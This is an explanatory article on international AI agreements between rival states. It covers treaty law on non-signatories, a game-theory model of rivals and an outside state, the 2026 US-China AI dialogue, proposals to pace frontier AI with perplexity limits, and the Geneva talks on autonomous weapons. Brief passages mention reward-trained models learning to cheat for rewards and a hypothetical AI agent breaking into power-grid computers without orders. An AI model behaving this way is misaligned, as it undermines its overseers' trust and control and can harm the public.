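# International agreements on advanced AI between rival states, and how they could be enforced on states that stay outside

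## Why an agreement between rivals depends on states that do not sign it

In international agreements on advanced AI, governments accept rules on how they and the companies in their territory develop or use the most capable AI systems. American and Chinese companies build most of those systems, so a worldwide approach to safety depends on cooperation between their rival governments, as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The two governments have begun to discuss possible rules.

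Much of the interest in a treaty comes from concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of mental tasks. The American law professors Martin and Kelly (2025) argued in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* that an unregulated race makes it more likely that some company or state will reach AGI before anyone is ready to contain it. They called for a narrow, binding treaty on the conditions under which anyone may develop it. Existing instruments, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, do not deal with AGI specifically.

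A treaty on advanced AI would bind only the states that accept it. Russia, Iran, North Korea or any other state with enough money and chips could decline. If the United States and China slowed their AI development, a state outside the agreement might use the slowdown to catch up or move ahead. The United States and China would therefore each have to judge the other's good faith and also what other states would do during the slowdown.

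### Consent and legal force

The general rules on treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties and has been in force since January 1980. The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever it is called. A state becomes a party to a treaty by ratifying it or by an equivalent act that establishes its consent, and in most cases signing alone is not enough.

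Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State" unless that state consents (United Nations, 1980). Article 35 adds that a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend the provision to create it and the state expressly accepts it in writing. If the United States and China agreed on a worldwide ceiling for AI development, their agreement alone would not bind Russia or North Korea.

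The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. That makes little difference here because, as LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains, the Convention largely codified customary law that was already binding.

A treaty's rule can also bind states that never joined if it becomes customary law. This can happen when enough states follow the rule over time and regard it as law, although a state that objects consistently from the start can usually escape it. States have no such established practice of limiting AI development. The UN Security Council offers a faster route, because its decisions bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them.

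A treaty can still affect outside states indirectly, by placing duties on its parties. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a draft treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. Article I of the draft requires each party to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other parties to prevent the development of superintelligence in states that have not joined. Those states would have no obligations under the treaty, and whether a particular measure against them was lawful would depend on other rules, such as those on trade or the use of force.

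Many agreements on AI are not treaties. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, for example, is a political commitment, a promise between governments that has no legal force. In it, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged serious risks from advanced AI. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is drafting guidance on how such commitments differ from treaties. Its drafting committee has provisionally defined a non-legally binding agreement as a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law (Fife, 2026, *Non-legally binding international agreements*). The words "as such" leave room for indirect legal effects. For instance, lawyers may use a political commitment to interpret a treaty, and it may have binding effects under a participant's domestic law.

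For rivals, a political commitment is quicker to make because nobody has to ratify it. It is also easier to abandon.

### Refusing, blocking, cheating and leaving

States resist agreements in four main ways, which call for different answers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews five sets of security arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Its cases include examples of every form of resistance except refusing to join.

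- A state can refuse to join. The United States helped to design the League of Nations after the First World War and never became a member. A state that refuses has broken no promise, so other governments have no breach to punish. They can make joining more attractive or staying out more expensive.
- A state can block the negotiation. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, works by a consensus rule: nothing passes while any participating state objects. Critics accuse Russia of using its objection to stop updates to the control lists. Other states can answer by writing a rule elsewhere without the objector, but the objector then sits outside it.
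- A state can join and cheat. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Other parties have a clear legal complaint against a violator, provided that they find out.
- A state can join and leave. The United States withdrew in 2018 from the Iran nuclear deal, under which Iran had accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Iran went on complying at first, then cut back as American sanctions tightened.

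An outside state here is one that never joined an agreement or has left it. The United States appears twice in these examples, so the problem is wider than a few governments hostile to Washington. A Chinese negotiator has reason to ask whether the next American president would stay in an AI agreement.

### Verification and enforcement

Verification means finding out whether a state is following the rules. Enforcement is what other states do to prevent, stop or punish a breach. Institutions that are good at verification often have little power to enforce.

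The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is the most commonly proposed model for AI. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a case to the Security Council. As Wasil and colleagues point out, the agency itself has no power to go further. The Security Council decides on sanctions or military action, and each UN member then has to apply the sanctions itself.

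Chemical weapons inspectors have stronger formal rights. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can request a challenge inspection of another party at 12 hours' notice, and the inspected state may not refuse. Syria used chemical weapons while it was a party to the convention and did not cooperate fully with inspectors. The other members imposed a mild penalty, suspending some of its rights and privileges under the convention.

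The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system. Wasil and colleagues treat the undetected Soviet programme as evidence that a ban without verification is weak. Martin and Kelly view the convention more favourably, noting that 189 states are parties, many exchange reports, and the regime has arguably moderated the risk. Both views can be right, since a ban may discourage most states and still fail to stop a determined one. For advanced AI, that one state may matter most if a single project is enough to overturn the military balance or to lose control of a dangerous system.

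An agreement also gives inspectors no right to enter a state that has not signed it. Without that state's permission, other governments have to rely on national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception.

### What an agreement would limit

An agreement could limit the development of AI, for example by stopping states from training models above a certain level of capability, or it could limit military use, for example by requiring a human decision before a weapon fires. Members of a US-China dialogue, writing for Brookings, concentrate on military use. They propose measures to make crises involving military AI less likely, ranging from mutual statements to binding agreements, and preparations to protect civilians if a crisis happens anyway. A state could follow all of these proposals and still race to build more capable models. If an agreement limited only development, states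 could still use any system below the limit in weapons.

Proposals to limit AI development usually target hardware. The largest models need many specialised chips, housed in data centres that use a lot of electricity, and few companies can make the best chips or the machines that produce them. Software, by contrast, can cross a border in seconds without leaving a trace. Negotiators can also measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and some draft treaties define their thresholds by it.

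Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, writing in Persuasion in June 2026, compared the industrial process behind advanced AI to that of making nuclear weapons, which is largely traceable, and concluded that governments could monitor and enforce a ban on superintelligence. This is an advocate's view, and the comparison is limited because AI chips have many ordinary uses and better methods allow a developer to reach the same capability with fewer chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of American policy, traces US export controls on AI hardware partly to the same underlying idea of "compute governance".

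### A game with two rivals and an outside state

A small game shows how an outside state can break an agreement between two rivals. Each rival chooses once whether to hold back on advanced AI or race, without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

If both rivals hold back, an outside state has a chance q of overtaking them, and then each rival gets 0. A rival that races stays ahead of the outside state. Joint restraint is therefore worth 4 × (1 − q) to each rival on average.

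| | Rival B holds back | Rival B races |
|---|---|---|
| Rival A holds back | A: 4(1 − q), B: 4(1 − q) | A: 0, B: 3 |
| Rival A races | A: 3, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Joint restraint is worth 4(1 − q) to each rival and joint racing is worth 2, so joint restraint is better as long as q is below 1/2. But racing while the other holds back is worth 3. Once q exceeds 1/4, joint restraint is worth less than that, and a rival that fully expects the other to keep its word does better by racing.

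So when q is between 1/4 and 1/2, the agreement benefits both rivals, but each still has a reason to break it. At q = 0.4, each gets 2.4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, but either can get 3 by racing while the other holds back. Both therefore race, and each gets 2. This happens even if neither wants to dominate the other, because racing protects against the outside state.

Babic and Wong (2026) describe the AI competition as a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing course alone: both cooperate, or both go their own way. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated.

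*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, gives building nuclear weapons as a possible example of a prisoner's dilemma. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that gets the bomb first can take 2 from its opponent. If both build, each loses 1 and neither takes anything. The AI game above is a stag hunt while q is below 1/4 and a prisoner's dilemma from 1/4 up to 1/2, even though the rivals' own ambitions stay the same and only the threat from outside grows.

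The rivals can protect the agreement in two ways. They can punish whichever of them defects, and a penalty larger than 4q − 1 (0.6 when q = 0.4) removes the gain from racing alone. They can also act on the outside state to lower q. If q is above 1/2, only lowering it helps, because both rivals would then prefer joint racing to the agreement and would have no reason to keep punishing each other for leaving it.

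### Is mutual restraint the rational choice?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, on the law and security site Just Security, that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The game largely supports this claim when there is no outside threat, because each side gets its best payoff, 4, when both hold back, and neither gains by defecting.

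But joint racing is also an equilibrium, because a rival that expects the other to race gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. To calculate how much confidence this game requires, let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 4p(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint has the higher average payoff only if p is greater than 2/(3 − 4q).

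| Chance q that the outside state overtakes | Value of joint restraint to each rival | Confidence needed in the other rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | above 67% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | above 77% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | above 91% |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 100%, and then only a tie |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | no level is enough |

An outside threat therefore weakens an agreement well before q reaches 1/4. When q is 0.2, each rival would still comply if it were certain the other would, but a one-in-ten chance that the other won't is enough to make racing the better choice.

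Some American analysts are far more doubtful than that. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, NIPP (2026), argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. It reasons that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. It cites Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet nuclear arms control as precedents. These cases are evidence that states cheat, but they don't show that China already plans to. Still, an American president who shared the paper's view would put p below two-thirds and would race even if there were no outside states.

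Good verification between the rivals would raise p, but even excellent audits in the United States and China would not change q. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. They were more cautious in 2025, when they expected monitoring and enforcement to be far harder for AGI than for nuclear weapons. They also suggested in 2025 that the leading AI states could begin with an agreement among themselves, as states did with the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but this would not change q either. Their claim about rational restraint holds in this game if the outside threat, q, is small and mutual confidence, p, is high. If q is above 1/4, the claim fails unless the agreement also carries penalties, and if q is above 1/2, it fails even with them.

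These thresholds depend on illustrative numbers and on the assumption that both rivals value each outcome equally, know q and agree on it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that they value the outcomes equally. He argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Suppose that restraint is worth 3 to the state behind, instead of 4. Racing alone is then better for that state than restraint as soon as q is above zero, and even joint racing is better once q passes 1/3.

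The rivals also play only once, so neither can punish a defection in a later round. Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), likewise starts with a single round between the United States and China. In this starting model, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root reaches that result without any outside state because the model is already a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement over whether restraint is rational is about which payoffs to assume.

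The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a state that races stays safely ahead of the outside state. If the outside state were just as likely to overtake a state that races as one that holds back, every payoff would shrink in the same proportion and the temptation to defect would disappear. This could happen if the outside state relied on stolen models, or on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because racing would then give it more to copy.

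Finally, the outside state's government can choose what it does, although the game treats this as chance. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people of the state that built it, so a government that understood this would have much less reason to build it. If that is right, q is lower than the rivals fear, and racing is also worth much less than 2 or 3 to them. But the argument works only on leaders who believe it. The page says some might not, and for them it relies on pressure from an alliance of world powers that do.

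## The United States and China: the talks of 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, their presidents also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. None of these steps limits how capable a model either country may build. Proposals for such limits came mostly from people inside American AI companies and face opposition in Washington.

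### The road to the September summit

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement.

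Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They expect to meet again in Miami in December. Their first two meetings also produced an extension of a trade truce to 10 January 2027 and a framework for cutting tariffs on some $30 billion of imports, which they had still not finalised after Shenzhen. The AI talks are therefore part of a wider bargain, and could collapse if the truce does.

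Expectations for the AI talks were modest. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides would try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators in China suspected Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

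Bessent led the American preparations. At talks shortly before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). But on 24 September, during Xi's visit, Trump ruled out any new guardrails. He said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

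### What the two governments announced in September

The White House listed the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed them in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two lists agree on the substance but differ in wording.

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
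|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| New vocabulary | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas people who want a treaty against superintelligence mean only systems far beyond human ability. If negotiators ever drafted a limit on superintelligence, they would have to agree on what the word meant before they could discuss the limit.

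Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Some have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. It could be useful if, for example, an AI agent run by a Chinese company broke into American power grid computers without being ordered to. Beijing could quickly explain that the intrusion was an accident, though American officials might not believe it.

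A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which suggests they still consider the existing arrangements inadequate.

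CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

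It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Neither the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November nor Bessent's account of it the next day mentions a session of the dialogue or any result. Officials may have met quietly, or later in the month. In any case, other governments have little basis for judging a dialogue without a published agenda or minutes.

### Humans in military decisions: Bessent's account

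Bessent described the understanding on military AI in a television interview on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

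A rule that humans must be involved in every military decision is different from one that covers only the launch of major operations. A ship's air defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and a system that fires by itself breaks the first rule but complies with the second. A swarm of drones that picks its own targets after a general has ordered the attack might also comply with the second. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike or only being able to cancel one.

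The Chinese account is more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the State Council published on its website, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. It records a joint decision on an action plan for the relationship as a whole, so the absence of an AI agreement is noticeable.

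The readout therefore does not confirm Bessent's account, but it does not contradict it either, because Beijing issued it before he spoke. The human-control language is at least compatible with what he described, and China had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in 2024. But that earlier promise appeared in both governments' statements, which made it harder for either to deny. More than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

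During the same visit, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports his reason, that it could hamper innovation. That position is consistent with a bilateral promise about weapons but not with a worldwide ceiling on AI development.

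### What the understandings require

| Understanding | Legal force | Are its terms defined? | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Political commitment | Only its general purpose | Yes, if the governments announce the meetings |
| Incident channel | Political commitment | No definition of an incident | Outsiders could confirm that it exists, but not that each side reports everything |
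| Humans in military decisions | No published text | No | Hardly at all |
| Military crisis memorandum | Still to be concluded in September | Not yet | Not yet |

The September texts look like political commitments, since they state intentions and contain none of the usual provisions of a treaty, such as ratification. The military understanding is even weaker. An unwritten promise can be binding under international law, but a court would want evidence that the leaders meant to bind their countries, and a minister's summary on television is poor evidence of that.

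It would also be very hard to verify. A satellite photograph of a missile launcher cannot show whether an officer or a program gave the order to fire. Even inspectors with access to the weapon would learn only how it was configured on the day they came, because a military could install a button for human approval and later remove the need for it with a software update.

None of the AI understandings mentions outside states, although the two governments discussed such states on other subjects. The Foreign Ministry's September list, for example, includes a joint position that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The governments said nothing comparable about who else should have advanced AI.

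The United States and China had an opportunity in November to include Russia in their AI talks. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on the same day as the bilateral meeting, and Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has the full text of their statement. It promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons but does not mention AI. It also calls the principle of state consent "of paramount importance", in a passage aimed at the International Criminal Court. Governments that take this view of consent will be reluctant to let other countries impose AI rules on them. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

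The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) in Washington has urged the two governments to use their AI dialogue to keep the technology from ill-intentioned third parties, including non-state groups. Brookings lists wider international cooperation among the questions the talks still have to address. The 2026 understandings do not provide for either.

### Proposals to slow down together

While the governments discussed communication, people at the AI companies were asking for something more ambitious. They worried mainly about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, companies and governments have less and less time to test a model before a stronger one replaces it.

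In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could support work on these tools without having decided when to use them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in an essay in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out the American legislation he wanted:

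- companies would have to assess the risks of their models and let outsiders test them;
- evaluators would work inside the companies;
- the government could block risky training;
- a company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one.

The waiting period is the part of Amodei's plan aimed most directly at automated research. It would give evaluators time to study a new model before that model influenced its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause, and companies could keep developing AI under his plan.

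Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November. They suggested that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

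### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Limits of this kind need a number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

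Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that come next. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1. An agreement might therefore bar anyone from training a model whose perplexity on a certain text is below a certain value unless they first show that the model has adequate safeguards.

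A limit on perplexity has advantages for negotiators. Perplexity is a single number that tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power and better methods. Unlike a limit on training compute, a perplexity limit would account for better methods, or at least those that improve a model's predictions.

The pace of change would make the limits hard to set. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error, on the company's own code. The evaluation group METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, a company could reach a limit long before the people who set it expected.

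On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections.

Perplexity doesn't reflect much of what makes models capable. After a model learns to predict text, companies train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. This can make it much better at programming while its predictions of ordinary text stay the same or get worse. Giving a model tools or having more copies work together can also make it more capable without changing its perplexity.

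Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. For example, a model that gives the correct next token a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25 on that token. If the company flattened the model's probabilities so that the correct token got 0.4 and every other token got less than that, the perplexity would double to 2.5. The model would look weaker, but its answers would be the same as long as it always wrote the most likely token. Inspectors would need access to the model itself to rule out such tricks.

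The remaining objection is that a cap on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which they could use to keep improving their models without approaching the limit. That could make matters worse, because models trained on rewards sometimes learn to cheat to get them.

Perplexity is also hard to use as a measure of how far a model is from human ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even fairly small models beat people at the task. Those models were far from superhuman at most work. Negotiators would have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which abilities, and that relationship could change with every new training method. Perplexity looks more useful as one warning sign among several than as the sole trigger for a treaty's rules.

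### The case against pacing

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, for instance through rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Anthropic or OpenAI would cope with testing requirements and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor would.

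Critics could point to Anthropic's lobbying. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, and it would have overridden some state laws. But the waiting period would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine how legislators write it, but does not show that the danger is invented.

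Another objection concerns China. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their technological lead. On this reasoning, the United States should negotiate limits only from a large lead, if at all. A country far ahead can stop to test its models without falling behind, and it has time to respond if the other side cheats.

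Suppose a Chinese company is eight months behind its American rivals, does not wait, and keeps up its own pace. If waiting adds 60 days to each generation of American models, the American lead is gone after four generations. If it adds 90 days, the lead disappears during the third. American companies that wait alone would soon lose their lead, which is the best argument for making the wait mutual.

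The calculation assumes that the Chinese company's progress does not depend on American progress, but it may. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while people familiar with the Chinese developers considered it one of several factors. To the extent that Chinese companies learn from American models, slower American progress slows them too.

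A large lead also makes agreement harder to reach. Salib argues that China will not accept permanent second place, and a wider gap gives it more reason to refuse a freeze, which would lock in a worse position. Meanwhile, the United States is trying to preserve its advantage. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The United States could give up its chip controls in exchange for Chinese restraint, but it could then no longer rely on them to stay ahead. Brookings lists the relationship between the controls and the dialogue among the issues still to be settled.

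### Reaching China and the states beyond it

Amodei's measures would work through American law, so they would restrain companies that operate in the United States. OpenAI's limits would restrain the companies that accepted them. For either plan to slow frontier AI development as a whole, Chinese companies would have to adopt similar limits, and in practice they would need Beijing's approval to do so. The employees' letter comes closest to addressing this problem because it calls for an international effort.

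Washington can deny foreign users a model that runs on an American company's servers, but not one that runs on someone else's. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, the Washington Examiner reported.

Open-weight models are a problem for any agreement between the two governments. Several leading Chinese companies publish such models, and governments in Moscow or Tehran can use them too. If the United States and China capped their most advanced systems but Chinese companies kept publishing models just below the cap, outside states would get most of the benefit without accepting any of the duties. They could also use those models as a strong starting point for building more advanced ones. Brookings names the treatment of open models as an issue for the dialogue. For states outside an agreement,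 this issue may matter more than anything the two governments announced in 2026, because withholding models is one of the few restraints that Washington and Beijing could impose on those states without their consent.

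## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons: how one state can block a rule

In the week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a much larger group of governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) opened on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November. Most of the governments taking part wanted to start negotiating binding law, but the conference only extended the talks for two years, without deciding whether the result will be binding.

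### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and the rules on particular weapons are in five protocols. Each state chooses which protocols to accept. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists 128 parties to the convention in *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, but only 111 have accepted the protocol on blinding lasers.

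A new protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore not have bound Russia or the United States unless they chose to accept it. Either could still stop the other parties from writing one, because the CCW works by consensus, even on its agenda. Løvold (2026) points out in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that the CCW, unlike many international bodies, cannot settle a procedural dispute by majority vote. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted from an aspiration to a requirement, which gives great leverage to any state willing to withhold agreement.

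A state may have reason to block a protocol even though it could simply decline to join. If the protocol were adopted without objection, it would appear to have every party's approval, and lawyers might later cite it as evidence of customary law. It could also make the state's allies reluctant to buy or host the weapons.

The consensus rule does not always prevent agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) points out that the CCW banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. The United States, Russia and China all accepted that protocol. But blinding lasers were a narrow category, and armies gave up little by renouncing them, whereas engineers can add autonomy to almost any drone or missile. The 2006 review conference is a less encouraging precedent. After five years of work, states failed to agree on a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines,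 as Austria's delegate complained in the United Nations record of the meeting.

### Support for a treaty

The number of states in favour depends on which positions and statements are counted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations by September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST, a legal news service. Tallies that include statements made in other forums put the number in favour of binding law above 100.

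Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding protocol and finish them by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish in one year. An expert group had done the preparatory work since 2024, and its final report passed by consensus on 4 September, but only after American and Russian objections had weakened it. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported the same day that diplomats doubted any agreement on rules would follow.

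### Russia's objection to the agenda

The first dispute of the conference was about who could speak. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia complained that the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer" to politicise the discussion. It demanded that observers speak only in a single slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Under its proposal, the whole slot would end if any party complained that an observer had broken this condition.

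Ireland replied that this would give Russia "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and Germany argued that it would take power from the conference's president. The United States also objected, although it shared Russia's dislike of a treaty.

In the week before the conference, this dispute kept two smaller CCW meetings from even adopting their agendas. Russia then objected to the conference's own agenda on the first day. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Politico's reporting that Russia also kept observers out and that delegates continued informally to get round its veto. They could discuss a text that way, but they still needed Russia's consent to adopt it.

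Procedure had already become a problem a year earlier, at the annual meeting of November 2025. The shortened meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

### How the text changed

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the final days. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but it includes the successive wordings in enough detail to show what the majority gave up.

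| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
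| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 text. Delegates said that the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30.

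By then the majority had already lost its main demand, since the 2:00 text no longer promised a binding result. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states that wanted rules had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing. Russia did not share that fear, because it would remain free to develop the weapons if the conference failed. Under a consensus rule, states that prefer almost any text to none end up making concessions to states that are content without one.

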